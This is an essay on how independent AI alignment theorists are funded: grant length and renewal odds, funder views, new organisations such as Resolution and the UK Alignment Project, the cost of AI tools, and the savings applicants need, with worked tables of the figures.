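Theorists who expect a problem to take five years also have to consider the chance that their funding will end before they finish. Suppose they have already won their first grant and each renewal has an 80% chance of success, whatever the length of the grant. With one-year grants they need four renewals, and the chance of getting all four is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. With three-year grants they need one renewal, so the chance is 80%.

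| Length of each grant | Renewals needed in five years | Chance of full funding if each renewal has an 80% chance | Chance if each has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 4 | 0.41 | 0.06 |
| Two years | 2 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| Three years | 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Five years | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The 80% is an assumption. Bergal and colleagues reported much lower LTFF acceptance rates, but those rates cover both newcomers and people asking for more money. Renewal rates for theorists with good records were presumably higher. A theorist on one-year grants would need about a 95% chance of success at each renewal to have an 80% chance of lasting five years.

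A funder would probably be stricter about a longer renewal. The theorist on three-year grants still does better if that single renewal has more than a 41% chance. The funder might also be stricter about the first grant, which the table leaves out. A fund with $900,000 can pay nine theorists $100,000 for one year or three theorists for three years, so longer grants make it harder to get a first grant.

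The calculation also assumes that every theorist has the same chance of renewal. If half have a 95% chance at each renewal and the other half have a 65% chance, the average rate at the first renewal is still 80%, but about 50% of the group last five years on one-year grants, rather than 41%. About 81% of the first half and 18% of the second would last that long. Whether this is good depends on whether funders are refusing weak theorists or strong ones whose work is hard to explain.

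Funders also refuse or delay grants for reasons unrelated to the work. In the comments on *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, someone who had applied at the end of April wrote that they had sent two emails over four months and received no reply. The LTFF apologised for the delay and for missing the emails. A theorist with a three-year grant from mid-2022 to mid-2025 would not have needed to apply during the worst of the known shortage.

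### Making the promise reliable

A long grant gives security only if the funder has the money. The FTX Future Fund's grantees learned that a funder may be unable to keep its promises, and the LTFF's reserve in July 2023 would have paid three theorists $100,000 a year for three years, with almost nothing left for anyone else. James Herbert, another participant in Carey's discussion, reported that CEA's grants for local community organisers had briefly allowed two-year renewals, until uncertain funding ended them. He had also heard from an early employee of the Good Food Institute's Indian branch that about five years of funding had transformed the branch's ability to carry out a long-term plan.

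Several people suggested ways to offer more security without committing all the money at once. Montgomery proposed long grants that either side could end with agreed notice. Another participant suggested an automatic smaller payment after each grant, for example $200,000 in the year after a $1 million grant. At the same rate, a theorist with a $100,000 stipend would get another $20,000, or $5,000 a month for four months. That would cover the gap in the earlier example, where one funder takes three months to refuse and a second takes three months to accept.

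A third suggestion was a closer relationship with the funder, with a shared understanding that support will continue unless something goes badly wrong. This requires no money up front, but it works only if grantees know what the funder expects. One Open Philanthropy grantee replied that few of its grantees knew the conditions for further funding or when they would get an answer. In a separate discussion, Open Philanthropy staff later said that its career-transition grants were one-off by default and mostly lasted less than a year, with doctorates the main exception.

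A doctorate is one way to get several years of support. A Manifund regrantor suggested that people who wanted to pay promising young theorists for three years with little evaluation should fund exploratory doctorates. An alignment researcher had described these as three to five years of nearly guaranteed funding, long enough to try two or more risky research agendas. Others replied that this works only if the supervisor lets the student pursue such questions without regard to publications, and they thought few supervisors would.

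Some funders active in 2026 offer terms longer than a year, but this is not standard. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* invited individual researchers to propose projects of one to two years. The Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* lets individuals apply for multi-year projects, but the institute may pay in instalments that depend on progress, which brings back some of the pressure to show results. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports that four Canadian projects in the Alignment Project, a funding coalition led by the UK AI Security Institute, received up to $165,000 each for one year, with a possible extension.

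Lightcone Commons has no rule against long grants, but its donors commit money only for the current round and must send it within two months of the final decision. A theorist who wants three years of guaranteed funding from Lightcone Commons donors would need them to pay for all three years at once.

The expected growth in AI philanthropy makes multi-year grants more realistic than they were in 2023. The risk of a crash, which Chen raised in November 2026, is a reason to pay in advance. If AI companies lost most of their value in 2027, a theorist with a one-year stipend would be looking for a renewal just as the main donors became poorer. One who had already received three years' pay could keep working until the end of 2029.

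## The case for short grants that can be renewed

A theorist paid three years in advance can keep working through a crash, but the funder can no longer spend that money on anyone else. Austin Chen of Manifund argued in a dissenting reply to Carey that giving a whole $300,000 to one senior person for three years would stop a funder from backing other, possibly better, people in the second and third years. Chen wanted funders to stay free to pay whoever looked best next year. Chen also thought forum readers were a skewed sample, because many of them would like to receive three years of money.

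Chen suspected that security itself makes people less productive. The most secure jobs, such as government posts, tenured professorships and positions at large technology companies, seemed to Chen the least productive per person, and the usual explanation is that competition keeps people productive. This is an impression, and it compares institutions that differ in many other ways. American technology companies can mostly dismiss staff at will, so guaranteed contracts can't explain low productivity there. Montgomery, the former grantee who had found short grants too insecure, replied with studies suggesting that job insecurity harms both productivity and health.

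Another reader pointed out that freelancers, who have very little security, probably spend much of their time looking for work. Chen answered that output matters more than hours, and that a freelance designer had once delivered decent work exceptionally fast. But few funders can judge a theory as soon as it arrives, the way a client can judge a design.

### Promising money the fund doesn't have

Chen's point about budgets is harder to answer. Small funds mostly raise money to give away over the next year, and donors complain if the funds keep it longer. Donors can't plan far ahead either. Chen's own giving, for example, had moved from global health to projects concerned with the long-term future.

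In a public question session in December 2020, the Long-Term Future Fund (2020) reported a balance of about $315,000, barely enough for a single three-year stipend. The fund had spent roughly $1.5 million a year for two years without building a significant reserve. Adam Gleave, one of its managers, expected donations to keep growing, so he thought the fund should give away nearly everything it received and keep only enough to smooth out fluctuations. A fund that relies on new donations has much less reason to save than a foundation with an endowment.

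A fund may also close before the third year. If the LTFF had promised a theorist three annual stipends starting in September 2024, the third would have been due just after its managers announced the fund's closure. Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund is also closing, according to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*. A funder can protect the theorist by paying all three years at the start, but then it bears the full cost that Chen described.

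Aaron Scher thought Carey was probably right overall, but he raised another drawback of long grants. They encourage people to keep doing what they proposed, even when something better comes along. Someone who has to apply every year anyway can propose a new problem with about as much effort as the old one. Scher expected people on one-year grants to change projects more often, which could be good for newcomers in particular. But they could also follow fashions, moving into whatever area a prominent figure was excited about that year, and a theorist might drop a hard problem just because a renewal was due. Scher proposed a three-year grant with clear permission to change direction.

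### Taking chances on unproven people

One participant in the 2020 session had noticed few second or third grants to independent researchers, and worried that people would drift back to universities and established organisations. Gleave answered that the fund was happy to renew a grant if the person had made strong progress and independent work was still their best option. But most grants paid for retraining or one-off projects, and the standard for renewals tended to be higher than for first grants.

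He explained this with "hits-based giving", in which a funder accepts many failures for the sake of a few large successes. The fund knowingly backed projects that would probably fail, so it had to be willing to stop funding those that clearly had. A funder that promised three years of support to every such project would spend most of its money on projects it had expected to fail.

Gleave thought employers couldn't take these chances as easily. Firing people damages morale, and internships and probation periods take up supervisors' time, so organisations often pass over candidates who might turn out either excellent or poor. A grant gives such candidates time to build a portfolio that employers can examine. The Long-Term Future Fund made a similar argument to donors in late 2024. Usually more than two thirds of the participants in each cohort of MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers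 with mentors, applied to the fund. The grants let them do useful research and build a record while they looked for jobs. On this view a grantee who leaves for a good job after a year is a success, though theorists can follow that path only if somebody is hiring them.

Asya Bergal, another manager, had a lower standard for people trying out AI safety research than for project proposals from people the fund already knew. If a newcomer turned out to be good, Bergal reasoned, the fund had in a sense paid for a lifetime of research. One answer in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Zhang, 2023) put rough numbers on this idea. Paying a researcher $100,000 a year indefinitely is equivalent to giving them about $1 million today, at a 10% annual discount rate. The respondent guessed that a decent number of researchers might be worth ten times as much as one who only just deserved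 funding. For grants near the margin, most of the expected benefit came from the chance that the person would prove surprisingly good.

Suppose a six-month trial costs $50,000 and one newcomer in twenty turns out to be worth $10 million. The fund then spends $1 million on trials for each such person it finds, which is cheap. This calculation assumes both the one-in-twenty rate and that the fund can recognise the person after six months.

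### Nine person-years of money

The same assumption determines whether short grants are better for theorists who need several years. Suppose a funder has enough money for nine person-years of work, and one applicant in five is outstanding, but the funder can't tell in advance which. It could pay three people for three years each, or it could pay five people for one year and then pay the best two for two more years.

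With three people, the chance that at least one is outstanding is 1 − 0.8³, or 0.49. With five it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 0.67. If the funder can tell after the first year who is outstanding, the second plan has a 0.67 chance of supporting an outstanding theorist for all three years. If the funder has learned nothing by then, it is choosing two people at random, and the chance falls to 1 − 0.8², or 0.36.

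Real evidence falls somewhere between these cases. Suppose the first year settles the matter with probability q and otherwise shows nothing. The second plan's chance is then 0.36 + 0.31q, which overtakes the first plan's 0.49 when q is above about 0.41. So the funder does better with short grants if a year of theory is decisive at least two times in five. The answer changes with the quality of the applicants:

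| Share of applicants who are outstanding | Three people for three years | Five people, then two, if the year shows everything | Five people, then two, if it shows nothing | How often the year must be decisive for short grants to win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 35% |
| 1 in 5 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.36 | 41% |
| 1 in 2 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 57% |
| 4 in 5 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 81% |

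Short grants are most useful when the funder knows least about the applicants. Among people who have already proved themselves, a trial year adds almost nothing, and the funder would have to judge it very accurately to gain at all. Carey likewise wanted long grants only for people with strong records. This also fits what Habryka said in 2020 when asked how he would spend a billion dollars. He guessed that he would pick about twenty people doing the best work on the long-term future and give each of them at least $10 million. At least for him, the LTFF's small grants seem to have come more from its small budget and the gap it saw in funding for individuals than from a belief that good people need frequent checks.

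These probabilities count only theorists whom the funder supports for all three years. Short grants look better if we count years of work by outstanding people. Both plans fund nine person-years, and one applicant in five is outstanding, so even a funder choosing renewals at random gets an average of 1.8 such years. If the first year reveals exactly who is outstanding, the second plan gets about 2.9. Random renewal therefore does harm only when a theorist's third year on a problem is worth more than someone else's first. Supporters of long grants believe this about hard theory, but a funder who mainly wants to discover talent has less reason to.

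Selection can also do worse than choosing at random. If outstanding theorists always wrote the least clear reports and the funder always kept the two people with the clearest ones, an outstanding theorist would be kept only when at least four of the five were outstanding, which has a chance of less than 1%. That is an extreme case, but rime feared a milder version of it, in which valuable work is hard to explain. The calculation also assumes that people on a trial year choose the same problems as they would with three years secured.

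### What a manager can see after a year

The LTFF's managers evaluated a grantee's work in detail when the grantee applied for renewal. All grantees had to report how they had spent their money, but most grants were too small to justify a detailed evaluation otherwise. With three-year grants, the fund might not have looked closely at a theorist's work until the third year.

However, the managers had little to compare that work with. In 2020 they scored each application from −5 to +5, but they did not formally write down in advance what a good result would be. Habryka, who had tried forecasting in his work on LessWrong, needed five to ten hours to make a useful set of forecasts and doubted that the fund could do this for many grants. The lack of a written standard matters more than usual for theory, because managers have to decide afterwards what would have counted as progress.

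The fund's managers also had little time for each application. Habryka estimated in 2023 that the fund made about 250 grants a year with the equivalent of one and a half full-time staff. If a full-time year is 1,800 hours and the fund accepted 37.4% of applications, the rate it reported for 2022 and early 2023, that leaves about four hours per application, including those the managers quickly rejected. Usually one manager evaluated the application and the chair checked it briefly.

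Funders also learn little from their refusals. Gleave told the Long-Term Future Fund session that he knew of no rejected application that had turned out really well, but he hadn't checked systematically and would have heard only about projects that someone else had funded. If the fund wrongly refused to renew a theorist's grant, the theorist would probably have taken another job, leaving the fund no sign of its mistake.

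### Monthly grants that continue by default

Chen proposed a grant paid monthly that would continue unless the funder decided to stop it. The funder and the grantee would first agree roughly on what the work should produce, and the grantee would send regular updates. Chen preferred frequent, relaxed contact to a full application round, and cited a saying among software developers that a painful task should be done more often.

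The arrangement suits a small fund's finances. A stipend of $100,000 a year is about $8,300 a month, so the fund commits a small amount at a time instead of $300,000 at once. It may also suit theorists better than its length suggests, because Chen's scheme renews the funding by default when a month's results are unclear. When the standard for renewal is higher than for a first grant, a year of unclear results usually ends the funding.

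The budget still limits how long grants can continue by default. A funder with money for nine person-years of work that funded five theorists and never stopped any of them would run out in less than 22 months. A monthly grant can also end suddenly. If a theorist got one month's notice and applied at once to another funder, which took three months to decide and another month to pay, the theorist would go three months without income and, at $5,000 a month, use up $15,000 of savings. Four months' notice would close the gap, but the funder would be paying for four months of work it no longer wanted.

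Elizabeth, another participant in the discussion, could imagine being really happy under this system if the grantmaker was a good supervisor, but she thought good supervisors were already in very short supply. Meeting each of 250 grantees for an hour a month would take 3,000 hours a year, more than the LTFF's whole staff had in 2023. Doing the same for twenty theorists would take only 240 hours, but the supervisor would have to understand their work.

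Others wanted existing funders to answer faster and more reliably. Michael Dickens had seen almost all grantmakers take three to six months and doubted that they could consistently do better. Zhang explained that the LTFF's slowest cases often involved legal complications, a new donor who needed persuading, or a worry that publishing the work would spread dangerous information. One applicant cared more about reliability than speed. Lightspeed Grants had answered their urgent application within a week, but the cheque had still not come two months later.

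Habryka, who ran Lightspeed, said the main delay in its larger round was getting funders to decide how much to give and which evaluators to rely on. He had allowed a week for this and now expected it to take about three. He offered advances to people who had been promised urgent grants, and was willing to tell other applicants their chances of funding, which for some were above 95%. Giving such an estimate takes a funder almost no effort, and a theorist who hears it in time can keep working instead of looking for a job.

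The applicant who was waiting for the cheque suspected that a process designed for organisations could never work well for individuals. They thought funders should either act more like employers, with regular feedback and rolling payments, or pay for particular projects. In the second case, they thought the payments should be generous enough to make up for the risks of freelancing, but not meant to provide anyone's whole income.

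## The case for moving theorists into organisations

Some people in the field think theorists who want funders to act like employers should look for jobs in organisations, because they blame most of the theorists' difficulties on working alone rather than on short grants. A three-year stipend spares a theorist two renewals, but it doesn't provide a colleague who spots the mistake in a lemma within a week, or a supervisor who notices that six months have gone into a dead end.

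### Doubts about working alone

Gleave held a mild version of this view when he managed grants for the Long-Term Future Fund. In the fund's 2020 question session, he wrote that organisations have huge advantages in structure and mentorship. He wanted a compelling case that no organisation would suit the applicant before he funded long independent work. He was happy to support people who would probably be good enough to hire within a few years, but he didn't want a large share of the field to work alone permanently. If organisations were growing too slowly, he preferred to help them grow faster.

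Some of Gleave's colleagues worried more than he did about perverse incentives inside established organisations, especially universities, and were more willing to fund independent researchers. Gleave said he might change his mind if he saw flourishing communities form among independent researchers, who could already publish and argue on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. In 2020 he still thought working independently was much worse than having a job, particularly for anyone who might want a conventional career later.

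Habryka was more favourable to independent work, but in 2021 he called it a pretty big trap for certain people. He thought many great things would come out of it, but that it would waste some people's talent and perhaps make them miserable. He said this while denying that the LTFF was sceptical of independent researchers, since he knew of almost no other funder that had supported as many.

A reader objected that the same warning applies more strongly to graduate school, which lasts five to ten times as long. Habryka said he was even more hesitant to recommend graduate school, but he didn't think the risk grew in proportion to the time, because many people leave a doctorate that doesn't suit them. The reader then suggested telling grantees that they could stop at any point and return the rest of the money, which Habryka thought the fund had done a few times. A theorist who has left a job for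 a stipend loses their income by stopping early, so permission alone may not lead many people to stop.

In 2023, shortly after founding the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Marius Hobbhahn called independent research a band-aid on a much bigger problem, which was that the field had many more capable people than jobs. Hobbhahn argued that independent research could serve a small group for a while, but that most people prefer a team and get more done in one, and that hardly anyone with a family or an established career would take the risk. Hobbhahn admitted to being biased, having just started an organisation that was hiring.

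All three were judging from applications and people they had seen, and none measured whether the same person does better work in a team. Their worry is plausible for theory in particular, because a theorist working alone can build for months on a definition that a colleague would have questioned right away, whereas a programmer working alone finds out quickly when the code fails.

### Too few jobs

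A participant in the 2020 session replied to Gleave that organisations didn't have enough openings for everyone who wanted to help. The participant said every entry-level AI safety job attracted so many good applicants that a rejection was weak evidence that the person couldn't have done the work. Bergal agreed, and gave this as one reason for being excited about independent work. Gleave largely agreed too, saying he often saw extremely talented people rejected from AI doctoral programmes that he was sure would have accepted them a few years earlier.

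The same participant argued that people had already shown independent work could succeed. The founders of the existing AI safety organisations had no mentors in AI safety, and independent researchers in 2020 had more support than those founders did. The participant saw an organisation as a formalised collaboration between independent researchers. But these examples include only people who succeeded. They leave out those who worked alone for two years and left without founding anything, as Möhn did after four years of trying.

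Hobbhahn guessed in 2023 that the field had between two and twenty times as many suitable people as places for them. The lower estimate is for people who could contribute within a month of being hired, and the higher one also includes those who would need up to half a year and decent mentorship. Hobbhahn used no formal method and relied on impressions from hiring, talking to other employers and watching good people fail to get into training programmes.

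The proposed remedy was to start more organisations. A funder could offer a group of up to five people a "starter package" of $100,000 to $300,000 each to cover salaries, computing and an office for about a year. A group of five would cost $500,000 to $1.5 million. The low end equals five separate stipends of $100,000, so a small funder would give up little by asking five theorists to work together. The funder's larger problem would be finding someone to lead them.

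Critics said the field lacked good research programmes, not organisations. Hobbhahn answered that a new group could spend its first year replicating or extending others' work and develop its own ideas later. This suits experimental research better than theory, because a founder with an unfinished framework may have nothing for four colleagues to usefully extend. Hobbhahn did name work that was ready, including research on singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how learning systems settle on a solution, and would have given that research at least $500,000 for a year. Timaeus, the nonprofit that developed around the theory after some early small grants, has since joined the largest theory organisation in the field.

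### Resolution

That organisation is Resolution, which first launched as Sequent. Coefficient Giving has promised it $108 million outright and another $52 million that depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing it needs. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), leads it. Its founders include other members of AISI's alignment team and Daniel Murfet of Timaeus, who gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics. Resolution wants the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, many working together in Berkeley and others remotely from places such as London and Melbourne.

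The sums are far larger than any theorists had before. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Coefficient Giving, under its old name, had funded about $12 million of technical work on alignment and oversight in the previous year. Resolution's grant is about thirteen times that. It could pay for 1,600 years of independent work at $100,000 a year, if there were enough theorists and someone able to select them.

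At the LTFF's acceptance rate of 37.4%, awarding 1,600 stipends would mean evaluating about 4,280 applications. If evaluators spent four hours on each, the time the LTFF could spare, they would need about 17,100 hours, or nine and a half years of full-time work. Coefficient Giving and Resolution went from their first conversation to a confirmed grant in six weeks.

Funding an organisation also means that the funder doesn't have to understand the theory. Habryka had to decide on Kosoy's stipend without being able to follow the central work. Coefficient Giving has to judge Irving and a few senior colleagues, who in turn judge the theorists and can follow and discuss their work every week. This is probably the best argument for organisations from a funder's side, but it is only as strong as the directors' ability to recognise good work outside their own specialities.

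Resolution argues for putting many kinds of theory in one place because partial successes can complete each other. One example is debate, a training method in which AI systems argue against each other and a judge picks the winner. Game theorists may prove that honesty is the best strategy in debate, but the proof is useless if ordinary training never reaches that strategy, and it takes people who study learning to find out whether it does. Resolution expects superintelligent AI perhaps within a few years. Over three years, two separate groups that exchange ideas every six months would do so six times, while groups that talk every week would do so about 150 times.

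Resolution's founders recognise the strengths of small groups, and plan to give a handful of research directors substantial control over their teams' direction, culture and hiring. They decided against joining an AI company because they believe safety research in the companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental. An independent theorist could make the same complaint about Resolution. Its directors have more freedom than company researchers, but somebody whose framework interests none of them still won't get a job there, and Wentworth's case for independence depends on such people.

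Agent foundations has only a small place in Resolution's plan. Resolution names five areas that it finds exciting, and lists agent foundations under game theory, alongside mechanism design (the study of how rules shape behaviour) and open-source game theory (the study of players who can read each other's code). It intends to start with only some of the five areas, and the final choice depends on which directors join. It also hopes to apply deep ideas from agent foundations to present-day language models sooner than their inventors planned. A theorist who wants to spend five years on what an agent is might therefore get a secure salary there but end up working on a different problem.

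Resolution also doesn't currently plan to recruit people who still need substantial mentorship. Its founders admit that they may make things worse for this group by hiring the experienced researchers who could otherwise have led new organisations. They would like somebody to create posts, similar to postdoctoral fellowships, for younger researchers with their own ideas. Gleave valued organisations largely for their mentorship, but Resolution, which has the most money for theory, offers little mentorship to the people who need it most, so a short grant may remain their way into the field.

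The $108 million includes a small regranting budget, which Resolution will pass on to alignment research elsewhere and to shared services that it depends on. Resolution has not published the size of this budget. Even 1% of the base grant would be $1.08 million, enough for ten stipends of $100,000 and slightly more than the Transformative AI Fund had when it opened.

### The Alignment Project

The other large source of new money for theory is the UK AISI's Alignment Project, which opened in July 2025. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the total at £27 million, or about $36 million, roughly what the LTFF gave away in nine years. More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in thirteen. The average award would be about £450,000, though grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million.

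A theorist without an institution could apply to the Alignment Project, but with difficulty. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) welcomes independent researchers and offers, in most cases, to pair them with an organisation that would receive and manage the grant. It also requires the lead applicant to have an employment contract with that organisation throughout the funding period, so doctoral students without such a contract could not lead a project. This suggests that an independent theorist would have had to become an employee, at least on paper, to lead a project, though they could join someone else's as a consultant.

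The funder then paid the host monthly in arrears, after the project had reported on its milestones. A theorist whose host wouldn't advance a salary would have needed enough savings to cover at least a month's living costs before starting. The funding agreement ended if a lead researcher changed universities. Stipends from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) were not tied to a university.

The grants were not long, either. AISI recommended four to six months for projects it paid for directly, and six to 24 months for the Project in general. So a theorist who went through a host institution could have received a shorter grant than the standard one-year stipend. The institute wouldn't fund a full four-year doctorate, although students could be paid for their part in a project.

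UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* asked for defined objectives, a method, expected outcomes and "clear, tangible outputs". Applicants had 500 words to set out the problem and another 500 for deliverables and a timetable. These requirements are hard to meet for someone still looking for the right definitions. But AISI had no preference between theoretical and experimental work, and each shortlisted applicant spent three or four weeks improving the proposal with an AISI researcher. Few small funders have time to help a theorist explain the work before judging it.

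The Project did fund theory. In the first round, the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT won a grant to study how rules and information could keep AI systems under control. Other grants went to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, for a training method with more predictable results, and to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for an AI system designed to be less of an agent. AISI chose these three grants as examples, and none is for agent foundations in the strict sense. The professors already had salaries, so the Project drew established academics towards alignment, which individual stipends rarely do.

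OpenAI gave $7.5 million of the total. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that AI companies have no advantage in many kinds of useful inquiry, and that conceptual and theoretical work outside them would matter most if today's methods stop working. "Independent" here means independent of the AI companies, which includes tenured professors, and the argument supports universities and nonprofits at least as much as it supports people on stipends.

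By the end of 2026 this source had closed to new applicants. The UK government promised a second round when it announced the first awards on 20 February. AISI later closed applications, and UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute expects to run other academic grants. Irving and some of Resolution's other founders had meanwhile left the institute, whose alignment team ran the Project. It is not publicly known whether their departure was connected to the change, but some of the people best able to judge theory for the government now work for a private funder.

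Some charities serve as an institution for independent researchers. In the 2020 session, a board member of IGDORE described two of them, IGDORE itself, which could receive money from some European funders, and the Ronin Institute, which could receive American grants. Such institutes usually charge less than a university, and they can act as a formal employer, which might have met AISI's condition. Another participant calculated that an American would be worse off employed this way. Payroll taxes were about the same as self-employment tax, but an employee lost a tax deduction that the self-employed can claim, and the institute took a fee.

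### What AI help costs

Organisations have gained another advantage since AI systems became good at mathematics. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released results from an internal model, with formal versions of many of the proofs. It withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. It also revised fourteen others.

An alignment theorist with such a model can prove conjectures much faster, but still has to decide what is worth proving. Resolution's founders suggest that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and at launch they thought models had far less of this judgement than the best human researchers. In the example of the agent and the off switch, a model could easily extend the calculation to any number of end states, but somebody has to ask whether it makes sense to draw the agent's goals at random.

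OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a study of how the company's researchers work with AI agents, shows the cost of heavy AI use. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the median researcher's use in October was worth $2,400 a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Over 250 working days that is $600,000, six times a $100,000 stipend and twice the most that the Transformative AI Fund usually gives. Fortune (2026) had reported a median of more than $600 a day in mid-August. This fourfold rise in about two months fits the recent growth rate that Emberson reports in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

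A theorist would not need as much as OpenAI's researchers, who use agents to write code and run experiments on a large scale. The company also doesn't pay its own list prices. The amount of use is a poor measure of the quality of the output, and researchers interviewed for the study complained about the agents' judgement. The table shows how smaller amounts would affect a fund that has $900,000 for stipends of $100,000.

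| AI use, compared with OpenAI's median researcher | Cost per day | Cost per year | Stipend plus AI use | Theorists the fund can pay for a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 | $100,000 | 9 |
| One fiftieth | $48 | $12,000 | $112,000 | 8 |
| One tenth | $240 | $60,000 | $160,000 | 5 |
| One quarter | $600 | $150,000 | $250,000 | 3 |
| The same | $2,400 | $600,000 | $700,000 | 1 |

At one fiftieth, AI use is an ordinary research expense, comparable to health insurance. At one tenth, the fund can support only five theorists instead of nine. There are no figures on how much AI use a theorist can turn into better theory, so a funder can't yet tell which row is right.

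Theorists who can't pay for AI use themselves have few places to ask for the money. The Alignment Project offered cloud computing and credits for using AI models with its grants, but only to the projects it chose, and it is closed. Applicants to a small fund can put AI costs in their budgets, but those costs compete for the same money as other applicants' living costs. Resolution, by contrast, expects to spend heavily on AI use and plans to raise at least ten times its original target of $100 million to $150 million if its automated research succeeds.

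Money may not be enough, because AI companies hold back some of their strongest models. Resolution expects that outside researchers will need good security to get access to those models, and it can spread the cost over all its projects. Someone working from a flat on a one-year stipend can't do much to reassure a company that its files won't be stolen.

The published models may still weaken the case for organisations by helping independent theorists. Much of a colleague's help is a quick reading of a draft, a counterexample, or a reminder that a result is already known, and a model can now provide some of this at any hour for a few dollars. It is less clear that a model can replace a supervisor who says the whole approach is wrong. Resolution's founders don't count on automation arriving in time even for their own purposes. Models make mistakes, and mistakes are very hard to catch in work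 that depends on a researcher's taste.

### When an organisation gives up theory

Theorists employed by an organisation can lose their jobs when it no longer wants their work. MIRI employed theorists in agent foundations for years, then changed its strategy and closed the team in 2024. Abram Demski, a member of the team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not found funding. He had spent much of his research time in the first half of the year on the discussions that led to the closure, and afterwards on applying for grants and jobs.

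Demski's main subject is "tiling agents", the question of when an agent that can modify itself, or build a successor, will preserve the properties that make it safe. The difficulty lies in trust rather than in exact copying, because the agent can't predict in detail the actions of something at least as intelligent as itself and so needs general reasons to trust it. Results on this question might also show when people can justifiably trust an AI system. Several people inside and outside MIRI told him to carry on with roughly the same research, so MIRI's decision doesn't seem to have been a judgement on his work.

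He opened an account on Patreon, a site where supporters pay a creator every month. He didn't expect it to become his main income, but he liked the idea of many people paying because they valued the work, which would spare him from regularly justifying it in grant applications. One reader pointed out that he would need hundreds of supporters at the highest level then on offer to make a salary. Even covering living costs of $5,000 a month would take 100 people paying $50 each, or ten paying $500. After readers urged him to offer higher levels, somebody signed up at $500. Another reader suggested Manifund, so that American donors' gifts would be tax-deductible.

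An established theorist on Patreon has no renewal deadline and depends instead on many small contributions. Supporters can leave at any time, but they are unlikely to all leave at once. Patreon also favours people whose writing already has an audience. Demski had one, and he planned to write more in public and hold some of his research calls openly. A newcomer with a difficult theory would probably attract few subscribers.

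Demski found secrecy another drawback of employment. MIRI had kept much of its research secret, which left him feeling burned out. He thought secrecy had slowed the work by cutting off the comments that public research attracts, and he could not see how secret results were supposed to affect the world. An independent theorist can choose to publish everything. Resolution also intends to publish openly and quickly by default, after checking whether a result could be misused.

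An organisation that stops employing theorists can still sponsor their work, as MIRI did for the Eisenstat Research Program in 2025, but sponsored theorists have to raise their own money.

Even with such closures, a job may be safer than a series of grants. Suppose an organisation has a 10% chance each year, after the first, of closing a theorist's team. The job then has about a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of lasting five years, compared with 41% (0.8⁴) for a series of one-year grants with an 80% chance of each renewal. The 10% is a guess, and MIRI is a single case. A theorist also loses less time to a closure if the organisation gives notice and severance pay, which a stipend never includes.

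But when an organisation closes, its whole team loses its jobs at once, while refusals of individual grants are usually spread over the year. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder so far, though Resolution hopes to add others once it has shown some success. If Resolution grew to 60 people and lost that funding, and half of them applied for $100,000 stipends, they would need $3 million at once. That is three times what the Transformative AI Fund had at its start, and between an eighth and a fifth of what Lightcone Commons expected to distribute in its first round across all kinds of projects.

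## Who can afford to take these grants

A 28-year-old American with savings could live on a stipend after losing a job at Resolution, but a colleague with two children and a work visa probably could not, even if a funder offered both the same sum for equally good work. Money, health and nationality all affect who applies. Public grant lists mostly give names, sums and purposes, with little about grantees' ages, savings or nationality.

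### Savings, partners and children

A newcomer does much of the work for a first grant before anyone pays for it. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, Wentworth told newcomers to read a lot, choose a strategy, publish a few posts about it, and revise it after getting feedback.

Suppose this groundwork takes four months of full-time work and the funder then takes three months to answer and pay. The table shows the savings different households would need, using assumed costs and take-home pay of $5,000 a month for a working partner.

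| Household | Monthly costs | Partner's pay | Monthly shortfall | Savings needed for seven months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorist living alone | $5,000 | $0 | $5,000 | $35,000 |
| Couple without children | $7,500 | $5,000 | $2,500 | $17,500 |
| Couple with two children | $10,500 | $5,000 | $5,500 | $38,500 |
| Single parent with one child | $7,000 | $0 | $7,000 | $49,000 |

Someone living alone who saves $1,000 a month from an industry job would need almost three years to put aside $35,000, while a postgraduate who saves $300 a month would need nearly ten.

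The groundwork can also be done in the evenings. One researcher who replied to Wentworth's guide never went without pay, because they kept an ordinary industry job and treated alignment as a hobby until they had a new income. They warned that some jobs use up all of a person's time or energy. Parents of small children have the same difficulty whatever their job. Academics may have it easier, since Wentworth thought many of them could redirect their existing research toward alignment before leaving.

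Another reader worried that people who long to be independent researchers might follow the advice too eagerly. This reader wanted them to decide in advance how long they would try and how much they would need to be earning by then to continue. That is sensible, but easier for someone with an old job to return to.

Wentworth thought the field had historically drawn mostly on undergraduates because young people have no established career to leave, will work for very little money, and haven't yet learned the academic habit of inventing impressive justifications for research. But much alignment research benefits from broad technical knowledge, which takes years to acquire, and he thought recruiting the young had left the field with too few people who had it. In 2021 he hoped better pay would attract older people. This is one person's impression, but he knew the field well, and the arithmetic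 is consistent with it.

### Health insurance

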